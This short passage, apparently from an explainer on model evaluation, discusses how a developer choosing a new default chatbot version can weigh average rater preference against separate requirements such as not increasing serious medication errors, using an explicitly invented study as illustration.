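A developer replacing its chatbot's default version has to decide whether the new one is better for its users as a whole, because it can't release a different default for each rater. A well-measured average gap is a reasonable basis for that decision when few people strongly prefer the old version. The developer can still set separate conditions, for example that the new version must not make more serious medication errors. In the invented study, A would have the better average but fail that condition.
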